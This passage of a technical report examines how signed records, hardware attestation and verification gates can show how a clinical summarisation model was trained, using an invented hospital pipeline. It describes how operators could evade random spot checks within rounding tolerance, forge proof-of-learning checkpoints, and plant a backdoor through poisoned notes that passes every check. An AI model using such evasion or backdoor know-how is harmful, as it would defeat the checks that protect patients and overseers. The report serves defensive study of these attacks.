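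These tests covered only inference, and the design cannot yet monitor the invented train step. NVIDIA's drivers need an operating system kernel, which the current version does not support, and the monitor cannot detect writes that happen on the GPU. Like PAL\*M, EVOLVE does not cover side channels, physical attacks or denial of service.

### Spot checks on GPUs without attestation

Many GPUs still in use, including NVIDIA's A100 and RTX 4090, cannot produce a quote. Ge and colleagues use a protected virtual machine on the main processor to check such a GPU's work. Their system is specific to differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the model. Such training computes a gradient, or suggested correction to the weights, for each example, clips each gradient to a maximum length, averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise.

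The noise makes the model less accurate, so a firm might advertise this protection for its clinical notes and then quietly leave it out. Running all the training on the protected processor would prevent that, but took 8 to 9.2 times as long in the tests on language models. Ge and colleagues let the GPU compute the gradients instead, and they keep the official copy of the model in the TEE. Each step then works as follows:

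1. The GPU computes, clips and averages the gradients, and sends the result to the TEE.
2. The TEE rejects the result if it is longer than clipping allows.
3. The TEE decides at random whether to check the step, with a probability of 10 per cent. If it does, it recomputes the result from the same examples.
4. The TEE adds the noise and updates the model.

The GPU has to commit to its result before the TEE makes its random choice, so a dishonest operator cannot cheat only on unchecked steps. If a check fails, the TEE stops training and issues no certificate.

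Recomputing a tenth of the steps at this speed would nearly double the run time if the GPU had to wait. Ge and colleagues therefore run the checks in the background and treat the model as provisional until every check has passed. On language tasks, the complete system took 4.4 to 14.9 per cent longer than the same private training without checks.

Random checks work well against an operator who cheats often. If 1 per cent of the steps are false, the probability that one randomly chosen step is honest is 0.99. The probability that 300 independent checks find at least one false step is

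```
1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%
```

Ge and colleagues calculate the probability from the number of false steps, *M*, and the chance *p* of checking each one:

```
1 − (1 − p)^M
```

The two calculations agree closely. In a run of 10,000 steps, 300 checks give each step a 3 per cent chance of being checked, and a 1 per cent rate of false steps gives 100 false steps. The second formula then gives 1 − 0.97^100, also about 95 per cent. This formula has the advantage of showing that, at a fixed checking rate, the chance of detection depends only on the number of false steps. An operator who needs only five false steps is as likely to escape detection in a long run as in a short one.

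Even without tampering, a GPU and a processor produce slightly different results because they round numbers at different points. The TEE has to tolerate small differences, so an attacker could hide small changes within them. To limit this, the TEE adds up the differences it finds and stops the run if the total grows too large. Ge and colleagues estimate that an attacker could still hide the equivalent of at most about 10 fully false steps across a whole run. The last column subtracts those 10 steps.

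| Equivalent number of false steps | Chance of detection at a 10% checking rate | After allowing for rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0% |
| 20 | 88% | 65% |
| 40 | 98.52% | 95.76% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 98.5% |

The first formula is a proven bound for fully false steps, but the correction for rounding is partly based on experiments. The limit on hidden changes can fail with a probability of up to 5 per cent. It also depends on the GPU and software, so an operator who changes the type of GPU must recalibrate the system.

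Ge and colleagues accept that the system will miss a few false steps, but argue that a rational firm would gain little from them. They tried three ways of steering a private model towards a more accurate one trained without privacy protection. With 50 false steps, the improvement was under one percentage point on five of the six tasks and about 2.3 points on the sixth. Attempts to identify the training data showed no measurable increase in leakage.

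That argument is weaker against someone who does not care about accuracy. Ge and colleagues also derive a worst case in which every false step exposes the same person. With *N* records and *T* steps, the formal limit on privacy loss grows by a factor of about

```
2N × √(M / T)
```

With 50,000 records and only five false steps in 5,000, the factor is more than 3,000, and the system would miss the attack more than half the time. They consider this scenario extremely pessimistic. The experiments also do not cover an attacker trying to plant a hidden behaviour in the model.

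Ordinary fine-tuning would require some changes to the method. Clipping limits how far one false step can move a private model. Without a comparable limit, a few unchecked steps could do much more damage. The hospital would also need to know that the TEE recomputed gradients from the 400 shards the data team signed, so the certificate would have to include the shards' digests.

### Linking the records of several steps

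The hospital's evidence must cover everything from the raw notes to the release, but an attested training run covers only the middle. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a framework from Intel Labs, focuses on the links between steps. Its threat model includes dishonest training platforms, model hubs and even producers. Each step runs in a TEE, and the prototype uses Intel TDX.

A program called the attestation client runs beside each step. It hashes everything the step takes in and produces, follows changes to the weights and settings, and collects evidence from the hardware. At the end, it signs a record with a key generated in the TEE. Atlas then adds something that an ordinary in-toto link lacks, by putting the digest of each input's own record into the new one. For the invented pipeline, the chain would look like this:

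```
F  fetch:     source files → raw notes, open model
P  prepare:   raw notes → 400 shards                   includes H(F)
T  train:     400 shards, open model → new model       includes H(P), H(F)
E  evaluate:  new model, test cases → report           includes H(T)
```

The hospital could trace the records back from the evaluation record to the fetch step. If the data team later replaced record P with a more flattering account of how it prepared the notes, the new record would not match the digest in T. AIBoMGen's records do not have these digest links.

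Atlas stores its records in the format of C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. C2PA developed its specification so that photographers and publishers could show where an image came from and how it had been edited. Its manifest, a signed set of claims attached to a piece of content, can also describe a dataset or model. In Atlas, the manifests hold digests of artifacts and hardware evidence, along with times and signatures. Existing tools supported models poorly, so Spoczynski and colleagues wrote a library of about 2,300 lines to produce and check the manifests. They suggest that in-toto could supply the policy for a whole pipeline, but they did not build this.

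Atlas stores the records in a modified version of Rekor, Sigstore's public log. Before accepting a manifest, the log checks its signature and the hardware measurements. The log also stores known good digests of artifacts and platform software ("golden values"). Atlas can give each pipeline its own Merkle tree and include each tree's root in the next, so a verifier has less to search when a model has a long history.

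When a step is about to use an artifact, the client asks a verification service to check it in three stages:

1. The service checks that the expected parties signed the records and that the artifact's digest matches its golden value.
2. It uses the hardware evidence to confirm that the expected software performed the step that produced the artifact.
3. It follows the chain of earlier records as far back as the verifier's policy requires.

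In the hypothetical pipeline, the service would reject a swapped shard 217 before training began, instead of leaving the hospital to find the mismatch months later. It caches the results for unchanged artifacts and checks independent ones in parallel.

Spoczynski and colleagues connected their prototype to Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning pipelines, and fine-tuned the language model BERT and a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. They ran the reranker tests on Intel Xeon processors, using versions based on Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B.

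| Measure | Preliminary result |
|---|---|
| Extra training time | Under 8%, mostly from producing manifests |
| Reduction in verification time from remembering results and working in parallel | Up to 50%, compared with an unoptimised version of Atlas |

An 8 per cent slowdown would add about an hour and a half to the invented train step. The second figure does not show whether verification is fast, because Spoczynski and colleagues give no absolute times and compare Atlas only with itself. They plan more extensive tests.

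The largest technical gap for the summariser is that Atlas's hardware evidence does not cover computation on the GPU, although Atlas does protect data moving between the processor and the GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues, who compare Atlas with PAL\*M, also point out that because Atlas hashes whole files, someone could change a record on disk after the check but before a program that samples records at random reads it.

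Atlas also trusts the verifiers, the users of the model and the transparency service to be honest. The transparency service runs the log and keeps the golden values. Spoczynski and colleagues expect both model vendors and independent organisations to run such services. If the firm ran its own, it would decide which digests count as good despite being a possible suspect, so the hospital should insist on an independent operator. The prototype runs the verification service in the same container as the attestation client, which is convenient for a demonstration but would give the hospital no independent check.

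Atlas requires hardware free of known vulnerabilities, and its threat model excludes side channels, physical attacks on the machines and denial of service. The security analysis consists of reasoning about the design, with no reported attempts to attack the prototype. Its claim that Atlas can reveal dependencies a producer has failed to declare seems too strong. If `train.py` downloaded extra notes during the run, the client could record the download only if it detected it. Blocking the script's network access would be a dependable defence.

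Spoczynski and colleagues contrast Atlas with EQTY's Lineage Explorer, an earlier tool that tracks the relationships between datasets, checkpoints and settings. They argue that Lineage Explorer offers no cryptographic guarantee that an artifact is authentic and depends mainly on information that developers collect by hand. This is a competitor's assessment of one tool, and it does not cover the hardware-based work that Petrie and Aarne mention.

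In their paper on EVOLVE, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest combining the systems by authenticating a model as it loads, monitoring the operation with EVOLVE, attesting the properties of the result with PAL\*M and storing the evidence in Atlas. They did not test this combination, and EVOLVE would first have to work with GPUs. All three systems exclude physical attacks from their threat models, so combining them would not stop a platform operator who had extracted an attestation key from one of its own servers.

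## Which attacks each kind of record detects

How much the hospital can learn from a record depends on who wrote it and who is cheating. The invented pipeline could come with any of four kinds of record:

- Producer's signature: the firm signs one statement at release, listing the shards, settings and model files that its own scripts reported.
- In-toto layout: the data team, the GPU platform, the evaluator and the release manager each sign links with their own key. The platform runs in-toto-run on the same machine as the firm's training script.
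- Platform's record: the operator's recording service observes the train step from outside and signs with a key that the script cannot reach.
- Hardware quotes: the prepare and train steps run in TEEs. A measured program writes each record and obtains a quote for it, and the train record includes the digest of the prepare record.

The table is this report's own analysis, based on how the designs work rather than on tests of real systems. It assumes that the hospital has the right public keys, requires every record the design provides, and compares all the digests.

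| Attack | Producer's signature | In-toto layout | Platform's record | Hardware quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the weights after release | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Someone alters a shard between the prepare and train steps | Missed | Caught | Caught only with the data team's digests | Caught |
| The firm invents a training run | Missed | Caught if the firm cannot use the platform's key | Caught, unless the training script fakes the result | Caught, unless the training script fakes the result |
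| A platform administrator changes the training and signs a normal record | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught, if the administrator works through software |
| Someone steals a signing key | Missed | Missed, but usually limited to one party's steps | Missed, for every customer | No stored key for these two steps |
| Someone with physical access extracts a hardware key | No such key | No such key | No such key | Missed |
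| The firm trains on poisoned notes and records them faithfully | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### Where the designs differ

All four kinds of record cover the model's digests, so swapped weights fail the hospital's check. SLSA cites a real software attack in which someone used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage from which Codecov's users downloaded directly. A record of the genuine build would have exposed the file.

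The hospital can detect an altered shard only by comparing two records. The firm's single statement is therefore not enough, and the platform's record must be compared with the data team's signed list. Hardware quotes reveal the change here only because both steps have one. A quote for the train step alone, like the platform's record, would need a second record for comparison.

A firm could fake a training run by taking weights from somewhere else and claiming to have trained them on the 400 shards. The layout requires the platform's signature, but the firm's script runs on the machine that holds the platform's key, so it may be able to reach the key. The firm also writes the layout, so it could list a key of its own under the platform's name. The hospital should therefore get the platform's public key from the platform itself. A separate recording service keeps the key away from the script,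 but the script could still download finished weights and save them as its result. Both the service and the TEE would then accurately record that the script ran.

SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes a related attack, in which a build claims a digest it did not produce, but does not treat it as a problem. In its example, a malicious build from a different code repository claims the digest of a genuine package, and the verifier rejects the record because it names the wrong repository. This check stops an outsider who imitates an honest producer. If the producer is dishonest, the record names exactly the repository and script the hospital expects, so the check passes. SLSA does not claim to address organisations that intentionally produce malicious software.

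An administrator who interferes with training defeats every design that depends on the platform being trustworthy. SLSA leaves this problem to the consumer, who should reject the platform's records unless its controls over administrators seem sufficient. An intruder can have the same power. In the SolarWinds attack, the intruder broke into the build platform and installed a program that added malicious behaviour to each build. In a TEE, a different training program would have a different measurement, and the host's software could not silently change the approved program while it ran.

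A stolen key does the least damage under the layout, because each key is valid only for certain steps. A thief can do more damage with the platform's key if it signs every customer's records, as AIBoMGen's does. Hardware can remove the need for a stored signing key. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a system that builds software inside confidential virtual machines and uses the quote as the signature, so the virtual machine holds no signing key for its records. Systems that generate a key inside the TEE, such as Atlas, still have a key that could be stolen. The evaluator and the release manager also still have their ordinary keys.

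Hardware attestation can be defeated by extracting a chip's key, but the other designs are no safer against someone who can open the operator's servers, because an operator can write a false record in them without touching the memory bus. Hardware attestation is at a disadvantage because the key can come from any genuine chip of an accepted type. A dishonest firm could buy its own server, extract a key with equipment like that used for TEE.fail, and forge quotes for a run that never happened. To forge the platform's record, the firm would have to steal the platform's key.

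No design catches poisoned notes, because every digest is correct. Arko and Asad point out that an attested build of backdoored source code reproduces the backdoor and accurately names the version that introduced it. Pal, Rai and Nag make the same point about models in an opinion piece for Business Today (2026), arguing that frameworks such as SLSA and in-toto move trust "from the artefact to the attestor". They cite LAION-5B, a public image dataset in which the Stanford Internet Observatory found over 1,000 instances of child sexual abuse material. A developer could have downloaded that dataset and signed a record of it in which every digest was correct.

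### What it means to trust no platform

*AIBoMGen* contrasts its approach with systems that start from "not trusting the platform". That description only partly fits hardware attestation. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether others can reproduce TEE software, notes that the verifier still trusts the processor, its firmware and the code inside the TEE, each of which someone has to supply.

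Arko and Asad classify the parties in their system as trusted, untrusted or out of scope. The operator's administrators and technicians are untrusted when they act through software, but invasive physical attacks by the same people are out of scope. The hospital is therefore in effect trusting the operator not to carry out such physical attacks.

The word "platform" can also cover two companies. A training service may rent its machines from a cloud provider, and a quote may protect the hospital from only one of them. SLSA's *Build Environment track*, a working draft, separates the build platform from the computers underneath it:

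| Level | What the evidence covers | Root of trust |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | How someone made the system image for the build | Signed provenance for the image |
| L2 | Whether the build environment started from that image | The provider's host software, which supplies a virtual TPM |
| L3 | The host software as well, with the build in a confidential virtual machine | The provider's hardware |

At L3, SLSA still requires trust in the build platform's control plane, which checks the quotes and supplies the build's inputs. The draft allows an outside verifier to check the quotes instead. Treating the control plane as untrusted would also require removing any back-door access it has to the build environment and addressing the risk of tampered inputs. If the GPU platform in the example rented its servers, L3 would remove the need to trust the cloud provider's administrators, but not the need to trust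 the GPU platform's own.

Relying on a signed quote also means trusting whoever owns the root certificate. According to Arko and Asad, an earlier system called TEE Compile builds software in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, and its certificates trace back to Amazon Web Services rather than a chip maker. A hospital that distrusted Amazon would gain little assurance from such a quote.

The hospital therefore no longer has to trust the operator if the root certificate belongs to someone else, the control plane has no way in, the chip has no flaw that the operator can exploit, and nobody attacks the servers physically. The hospital, or someone it trusts, must also have examined the measured program. This is a substantial gain, since dishonest or compromised administrators are a more common danger than people with probes on the memory bus. But the hospital is then trusting other parties instead. SLSA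 accepts that some trusted platforms are unavoidable and recommends keeping them few and examining them well.

### Two arguments about different suspects

*AIBoMGen* objects that systems based on TEEs depend on particular hardware, cost more, tie users to a platform, and assume near-perfect isolation despite a history of side-channel flaws in Intel's SGX and TDX. A locked-down platform avoids all four problems at the start, and its operator can add a TEE later.

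Hardware dependence is the strongest of these arguments, because many GPUs in use cannot produce an attestation quote. The strength of the cost argument depends on how much of the pipeline needs a quote. Pal, Rai and Nag describe an illustrative system that reads chest scans in 200 hospitals and contains about 11,500 software packages. Five components, including the model checkpoint and the build pipeline, lie on every path from a defect to a missed diagnosis. Pal, Rai and Nag would reserve expensive controls, including hardware attestation of the training run, for those five.

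Both approaches cause lock-in, because a firm can get an attestation quote only from certain chips and an AIBoMGen record only by training on the AIBoMGen platform.

A flaw in the TEE, such as a side channel, may let the operator read secrets or, in the worst case, forge quotes. Without a TEE, the operator can already read the data and sign false records. Side channels are therefore a good reason not to rely on hardware alone, but they are a weak argument for relying on the operator's own signed records to detect the operator's misconduct.

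Arko and Asad argue that release notes, signed checksums and records from a build service show only that some system made a statement, and that without a hardware root of trust, anyone with a signing key can write a false one. They work for Confidential.ai, which develops Kettle, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their reasoning is still sound when the operator is the suspect, because a dishonest operator can put a valid signature on a false record.

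AIBoMGen is designed mainly to detect dishonest model creators, whereas Arko and Asad want to detect a dishonest or compromised build platform. Which argument applies depends on how the producer, operator and verifier are related.

| Relation | Platform's signature | Hardware quote |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital doubts the firm and trusts an independent operator | Sufficient | Useful if someone breaks into the operator's systems |
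| The firm trains on its own machines | No better than the firm's own signature | Stops changes made through software, but the firm can open its own servers |
| The hospital or the firm doubts the operator | Only evidence of what the operator claimed | Stops administrators, but not a physical attack |
| The firm and the operator work together | No protection | Stops changes made through software, but not a physical attack |
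| The firm checks its own pipeline for mistakes and rogue staff | Usually sufficient | Hard to justify, unless the data is highly sensitive |

The hardest case is when the producer is also the operator. A recording service adds no assurance for an outsider, because the suspect runs it. A TEE quote is better, but it comes from a server in the suspect's own building, a situation that TEE designers exclude from their threat models. The firm could instead train in an independent data centre or let an outsider control access to the machines, though either way the hospital would have to rely on someone outside the firm.

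According to SLSA, use within a single organisation is the easiest case, because one organisation doesn't have to trust another. Buyers of vendor software, such as the hospital, may have no public source code to compare with the product, so they have to judge how trustworthy the vendor's claims are.

### Custom code, secrecy, portability and checking

AIBoMGen forbids custom training code, though its developers suggest that TEEs could later allow it. A TEE alone would not be enough, because it protects everything inside from the host but does not protect the recording program from a training script in the same virtual machine. In Kettle's current release, the project's build runs in the same confidential virtual machine as Kettle itself. A script that took control of that virtual machine could request a quote from the chip on a false statement without stealing the chip's key.

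Arko and Asad plan to run the build in an inner sandbox. This follows an earlier system by Hugenroth and colleagues, which records the source code's digest before the untrusted build starts and isolates the build from the recorder. They also plan to cut the build's network access once the inputs have arrived. A training service would need both measures before it could safely accept the firm's `train.py`. In either design, custom code must be isolated from the recorder, and hardware also isolates the recorder from the operator.

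Hardware has a clear advantage in secrecy. On an ordinary platform the operator can read the clinical notes and the model. Kettle's optional confidential mode, meant for private source code, would suit the notes too:

1. The firm sends a nonce with its request for a virtual machine. The host puts it in a field that the chip includes in every quote from that machine.
2. The virtual machine creates a key pair for an encrypted connection. It obtains a quote that contains a digest of its public key and the nonce.
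3. The firm checks the quote and the measurement, and only then sends the notes over a connection that ends inside the virtual machine.

The operator sees only encrypted traffic. The nonce also shows that the host started this machine for the firm's request. Without this mode, Kettle's host receives the source in readable form before the build starts, so using a TEE does not guarantee secrecy.

The firm may also want to hide its training code from the hospital. *Attestable Audit* (2026) uses a measured build program that takes in private source code *S* and private settings *C*, and produces a private program *B*. It publishes three values and a quote over their combined digest:

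```
d     = ( H(S), H(C), measurement of B )
quote = attestation report over H(d)
```

The hospital could then recognise the program from a later quote and connect it to one version of the source, without receiving the program or the source. The build program has to be open source and reproducible, or at least publicly available as a finished program. Linking the program to its source does not show that the source is any good, so the hospital would still need evidence from someone who had examined the version with that digest.

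The platform's record is more portable than hardware quotes because the operator can make it on any GPU and the hospital can check it with ordinary signature software. Quotes from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA have different formats. In *TrustMee*, Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) note that a verifier has to add and trust new code for each type of hardware, often for risky tasks such as reading complex binary files. Their system lets the evidence arrive with its own checking program. The verifier runs this program and includes its digest in the result, along with the signer's public key if the program is signed. The hospital would then need one general tool, but it would have to know which checking programs to accept.

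Someone examines a platform operator's controls once, and software can then check each record automatically. SLSA calls this principle "trust platforms, verify artifacts". It is efficient, but the examination depends heavily on what the operator chooses to reveal.

Hardware attestation requires someone to audit the measured program and reproduce its reference value. This takes time and, as *They don't care about this* observes, more expertise than most end users have. Kettle's releases are reproducible, so outsiders can calculate the measurements and publish a signed list of acceptable ones. A hospital that uses such a list also has to trust whoever publishes it.

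After that, software on the verifier's own computer can check each Kettle build. Kettle's procedure does not check whether the chip maker has revoked a certificate, so a hospital worried about extracted keys should add that step.

### A quote and a platform signature together

The operator of a platform like AIBoMGen could put its worker in a TEE and keep the same format for its records. For the invented train step, this would work as follows:

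1. The measured program trains the model and writes the SLSA provenance statement.
2. It requests a quote with the statement's digest in the data field.
3. The platform's recording service checks the quote and writes a second statement that refers to it.
4. The service signs both statements with the platform's key.

The quote has to go outside the provenance statement, because adding it would change the digest that it contains.

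Requiring both the platform's signature and the quote detects more attacks than requiring either alone. An administrator could sign a false record but could not get a matching quote through software, and someone who stole only the platform's key would also lack the quote. A firm that forged a quote with a key from its own server would lack the platform's signature. However, the platform's operator could produce both if it extracted a hardware key from one of its own machines, so requiring both would not detect that attack.

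In-toto already has a predicate for the second statement. *Software Supply Chain Attribute Integrity (SCAI)* (2022) defines a format for claims about an artifact or the tools that made it, with evidence for each claim. In its worked example, a developer compiles a library on a machine with Intel SGX, and the compiler records the claim "attested platform" with the hardware evidence attached. Each claim can have four fields, of which only the attribute is compulsory in in-toto's Go library. For the train step, a claim might look like this:

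```
{
  "attribute":  "TRAINED_IN_CONFIDENTIAL_VM",
  "target":     { "name": "train-provenance.json",
                  "digest": {"sha256": "2ac96f..."} },
  "conditions": { "debugMode": false },
  "evidence":   { "name": "tdx-quote.bin",
                  "digest": {"sha256": "7e41d8..."} }
}
```

The evidence field identifies the quote by its digest, so the firm must deliver the quote as a separate file. in-toto's *scai demos* includes a command-line tool that uses a written policy to check such claims against their evidence. The hospital also needs software that can verify the chip maker's quote.

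SLSA's draft comes closest to a standard procedure. From L2 upwards, a program in the build environment must sign a statement that ties the quote from start-up to the build's ID. The draft suggests SCAI for this statement, which doesn't directly tie the quote to the build's outputs. The hospital would have to match the ID with the one in the provenance and trust the platform to have assigned it correctly.

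Kettle binds its quote more tightly to the in-toto statement by including the statement's digest in the quote. The quote serves as the signature, so Kettle omits the DSSE envelope. Existing tools can read the statement, but tools that look for a signature in a DSSE envelope have none to check. Atlas, by Spoczynski and colleagues, uses C2PA manifests instead.

A newer internet standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), sets out a common design for transparency services, which publish signed statements, so that statements and logs from different suppliers can work together. The platform could register its provenance and its SCAI statement with such a service, but the platform and the hospital would still have to agree on what the statements contain. SCAI's attribute is free text, so one platform might write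 `TRAINED_IN_CONFIDENTIAL_VM` and another `TEE_TRAINING` for the same fact, and the hospital's policy would have to recognise both.

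## Deciding whether to use a model from its records

The hospital has received the invented firm's summariser and a folder of signed records. Someone has to decide whether clinicians may use the summariser, and decide again when the next update arrives. The hospital therefore needs written rules that a program can apply.

### A gate with three outcomes

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos propose such a program, which they call a promotion gate, in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*. Every model, dataset or software package has to pass the gate before it enters a trusted environment. The gate reads two sets of claims. The training claims describe how the producer made the model, including its data, code, software and settings. The release claims describe how to load and run it safely:

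- its name, version and digest, and optionally who signed it;
- the file format, with a list of forbidden formats;
- whether the download contains code of its own, such as a custom loader;
- the results of malware scans and the versions of the scanners;
- a summary of basic tests;
- the permissions it needs, such as access to the network, files or a GPU.

The format matters because Pickle, Python's usual way of saving objects, can run a program as soon as someone opens the file.

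The gate checks the format, verifies any signatures and provenance, and scans the files. It can also use reports from security tools that monitor the model as it runs, such as a report of the model trying to contact an outside server. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records the reason.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos allow for models that lack trustworthy provenance. In their example, a team downloads a model with no signing identity, in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and lists fixes, such as a safer format or a signature. If a trial run in isolation then shows suspicious behaviour, the gate blocks the model.

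*Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a position paper that proposes tests but reports no results. The tests would recreate the torchtriton attack, run the gate on malicious files collected from Hugging Face, and try it on models with planted backdoors. Coverage would be the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100 per cent, so the figure will mean little without the planned count of false alarms on clean files.

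### A policy for the clinical summariser

The hospital's policy could have five checks. It treats a missing record differently from a wrong one.

| Check | If the record is missing | If the record is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The release manager signed the version that the hospital ordered, with the digests of the four files it received | Quarantine | Block |
| 2. The GPU platform signed provenance for the same four digests, with the expected `builder.id` | Quarantine | Block |
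| 3. The data team signed a list of 400 shards, and the provenance lists exactly those shards | Quarantine | Block |
| 4. The training code and settings have digests that a reviewer has approved | Quarantine | Quarantine |
| 5. The evaluator signed a passing report for the same four digests | Quarantine | Block |

A single block overrides any number of quarantines. Check 4 never blocks, because an unfamiliar digest may only mean the firm improved its script and nobody has reviewed the new version yet.

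Suppose the hospital runs the policy on three versions of the delivery.

| Check | Complete | Missing | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Release | Four digests match | Four digests match | Four digests match |
| 2. Training | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Shards | 400 match | 400 match | 399 match; shard 217 is a41e07 in one record and d90b5c in the other |
| 4. Code and settings | Approved | Approved | Approved |
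| 5. Evaluation | Pass | No report | Pass |
| Outcome | Allow | Quarantine | Block |

The missing report may exist, and if the firm sends it the next day, the hospital can run the gate again and allow the same model. The contradictory delivery is harder to repair because, according to the platform's record, the model has already been trained on a shard 217 that differs from the one on the data team's signed list. The firm would normally have to retrain the model. The data team might say that it signed an outdated list and offer a corrected one, but a dishonest team would say the same, so a person should investigate.

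An attacker who deletes the data team's list from the contradictory delivery turns a block into a quarantine. The hospital must therefore prevent its clinicians from using a quarantined model as strictly as it does a blocked one. If the gate released quarantined models after a week without objections, an attacker could get the model released by deleting the list and waiting.

### A working check in a container cluster

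Many organisations run their models on Kubernetes, which can consult a policy program before it starts a pod, a small group of containers. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, describes a working policy for one such program, Kyverno, in a cluster with no route to the internet. The model's files are packed in a container image, which the pod opens as a storage volume. This is a shortened version with new comments:

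```
attestations:
  - name: mlbom
    intoto: { type: https://cyclonedx.org/bom }
validations:
  # The image comes from the internal registry, by digest
  - expression: images.volumes.all(i, ... i.contains('@sha256:'))
  # The operator signed the image
  - expression: images.volumes.map(i,
      verifyImageSignatures(i, [attestors.operator])).all(n, n > 0)
  # The operator also signed an AIBOM for it
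  - expression: ... verifyAttestationSignatures(i, attestations.mlbom, ...)
  # The AIBOM gives a licence that the site allows
  - expression: ... l.license.id in ['Apache-2.0', 'MIT']
```

Mikhalev tests the policy every day with seven pods, only one of which the cluster should admit. On 18 October 2026, the cluster admitted the correct one. The refused pods included one with an unsigned model, one with a stranger's signature and one with no AIBOM. The test also checks that each refusal comes from the right rule, because a typo in the policy could make the cluster refuse every pod, and those refusals could look like successes. In another case, the cluster refused a model signed with the trusted key because its AIBOM listed GPL version 3 as the model's only licence.

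The policy does not check how the model was trained. The hospital could add a rule requiring SLSA provenance signed by the GPU platform, but the digests would not match. Kyverno looks for statements about the container image, while the platform's provenance covers the four model files inside the image and the data team's list covers the shards.

Running the five checks once, when the model arrives, would be simpler. The intake program could then pack the approved files into an image and sign a SLSA verification summary for that image's digest. The cluster would admit only images with such a summary. The intake program's key would need careful protection, because anyone who stole it could get any model admitted.

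### Poisoned data and backdoors

Suppose someone on the data team writes 300 false notes in which a rare drug name is always followed by a summary that leaves out the patient's allergies. The team then hashes the shards and signs the list. The platform trains on exactly those shards, the evaluator honestly reports a pass, and all five checks succeed. The hospital has accepted a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger.

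The model's digest does not show this. The hospital can recognise a bad model by its digest only after someone has identified that exact file as bad.

Ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor too. If the drug name appears in one note in 100,000 and the evaluator uses 5,000 randomly chosen notes, the chance that at least one contains the trigger is

```
1 − 0.99999^5000 ≈ 5%
```

Even then, a single missing allergy could pass for an ordinary mistake.

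*Attesting LLM Pipelines* acknowledges that file scans cannot fully detect subtle backdoors and that finding them may require task-specific tests. Its planned experiment with backdoored models covers only models with insufficient provenance, which the gate can quarantine for that reason alone. A backdoored model with complete and valid records would be a harder test.

Records are more useful once someone notices a problem. The law firm Foley gives the example of a manufacturer whose inspection system starts missing defects after an update. The cause could be corrupted training data, a tampered model file, a vulnerable library or a gradual change in the model's performance. If the hospital traced bad summaries to one shard, it could search its provenance statements for every other model trained on that shard.

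### Why a second training run may not match

A sceptical user can rebuild ordinary software from source and compare digests, as Debian's independent rebuilders do. Rebuilding the summariser would take eight GPUs 18 hours and 41 minutes, and would require the clinical notes, which the hospital may have no right to see. Even then, the new weights might have a different digest.

This happens because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4.

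| Order | First sum | Final sum |
|---|---|---|
| (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 | 100.4, rounded to 100 | 100.4, rounded to 100 |
| 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) | 0.8 | 100.8, rounded to 101 |

A GPU keeps more digits but still rounds, so its sums can also depend on the order of addition. It divides a long sum among thousands of threads, and some operations add the partial results in whatever order the threads finish. A different chip or library version may divide the sum differently. During training, a small change in one weight affects the next correction to all the others, so the difference can grow over thousands of steps.

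Training libraries can reduce the variation. PyTorch has a setting that makes it use deterministic algorithms where they exist, though this often makes training slower. Two runs with the same seed, data order, software and type of chip can then produce identical weights. PyTorch does not guarantee this across different releases or hardware, so anyone who wants to repeat a run needs an exact record of both.

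If the digests differ, the hospital can't tell from them whether the cause was rounding or sabotage. A checker has to compare the weights themselves and tolerate small differences, so an attacker could make changes small enough to pass, as in Ge and colleagues' spot checks.

### Repeating part of the run

An auditor could repeat selected parts of the run instead. If the platform saves a checkpoint every 15 minutes, the run has 75 segments. The auditor waits until the platform has signed the digests of all the checkpoints, then chooses five segments at random, reruns each from its starting checkpoint and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. This takes about ten GPU-hours, plus the time to transfer the data.

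| What the platform did | False segments | Chance that five checks find one |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped after one pass and invented the other two | 50 of 75 | 99.7% |
| Interfered with ten segments | 10 of 75 | 52% |
| Planted a backdoor during one segment | 1 of 75 | 7% |

These percentages assume that the auditor always recognises a false segment. Like the spot checks, the method would probably miss a brief, targeted change.

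Checkpoints also take up a lot of storage. A 14 GB model has about 7 billion weights if each takes two bytes. A common optimiser setup keeps three four-byte numbers per weight, so a checkpoint from which training can resume takes about 84 GB. Keeping all the checkpoints would require more than 6 TB. The auditor also needs access to the notes and, ideally, the same type of GPU.

### Proof-of-learning

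Proof-of-learning, introduced in 2021, uses this kind of partial repetition as evidence that a producer trained a model. The producer hands over its checkpoints, settings and data order. The verifier repeats some of the training steps and accepts them if the resulting weights are close enough to the producer's. From 2022, other researchers published attacks that forged such evidence with less computation than honest training requires.

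A simplified attack shows why the tolerance matters. Suppose a firm has stolen a finished model whose weights lie 100 units from a plausible starting point, and the verifier tolerates an error of 0.05 units per step. Without training anything, the firm invents 10,000 checkpoints in a straight line between the two, each 0.01 units from the last, and claims to have used a tiny learning rate. When the verifier repeats any step, the weights barely move, so they end up within 0.05 units of the next checkpoint and the verifier accepts it.

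Signed records would make this forgery harder. If the parties had agreed on the learning rate in `run.json` beforehand, the firm could not choose a tiny one to suit its purpose. It also could not invent training data if it had to use the 400 signed shards. But the verifier would still need a tolerance. Fine-tuning is a difficult case because the finished weights are usually close to the open model's, so a forger has less distance to cover.

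### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training needs no tolerance because it covers an exact calculation, usually done with whole numbers instead of rounded decimals. The calculation starts from a committed dataset and starting model and ends with the finished weights. The hospital could check the proof without seeing the notes.

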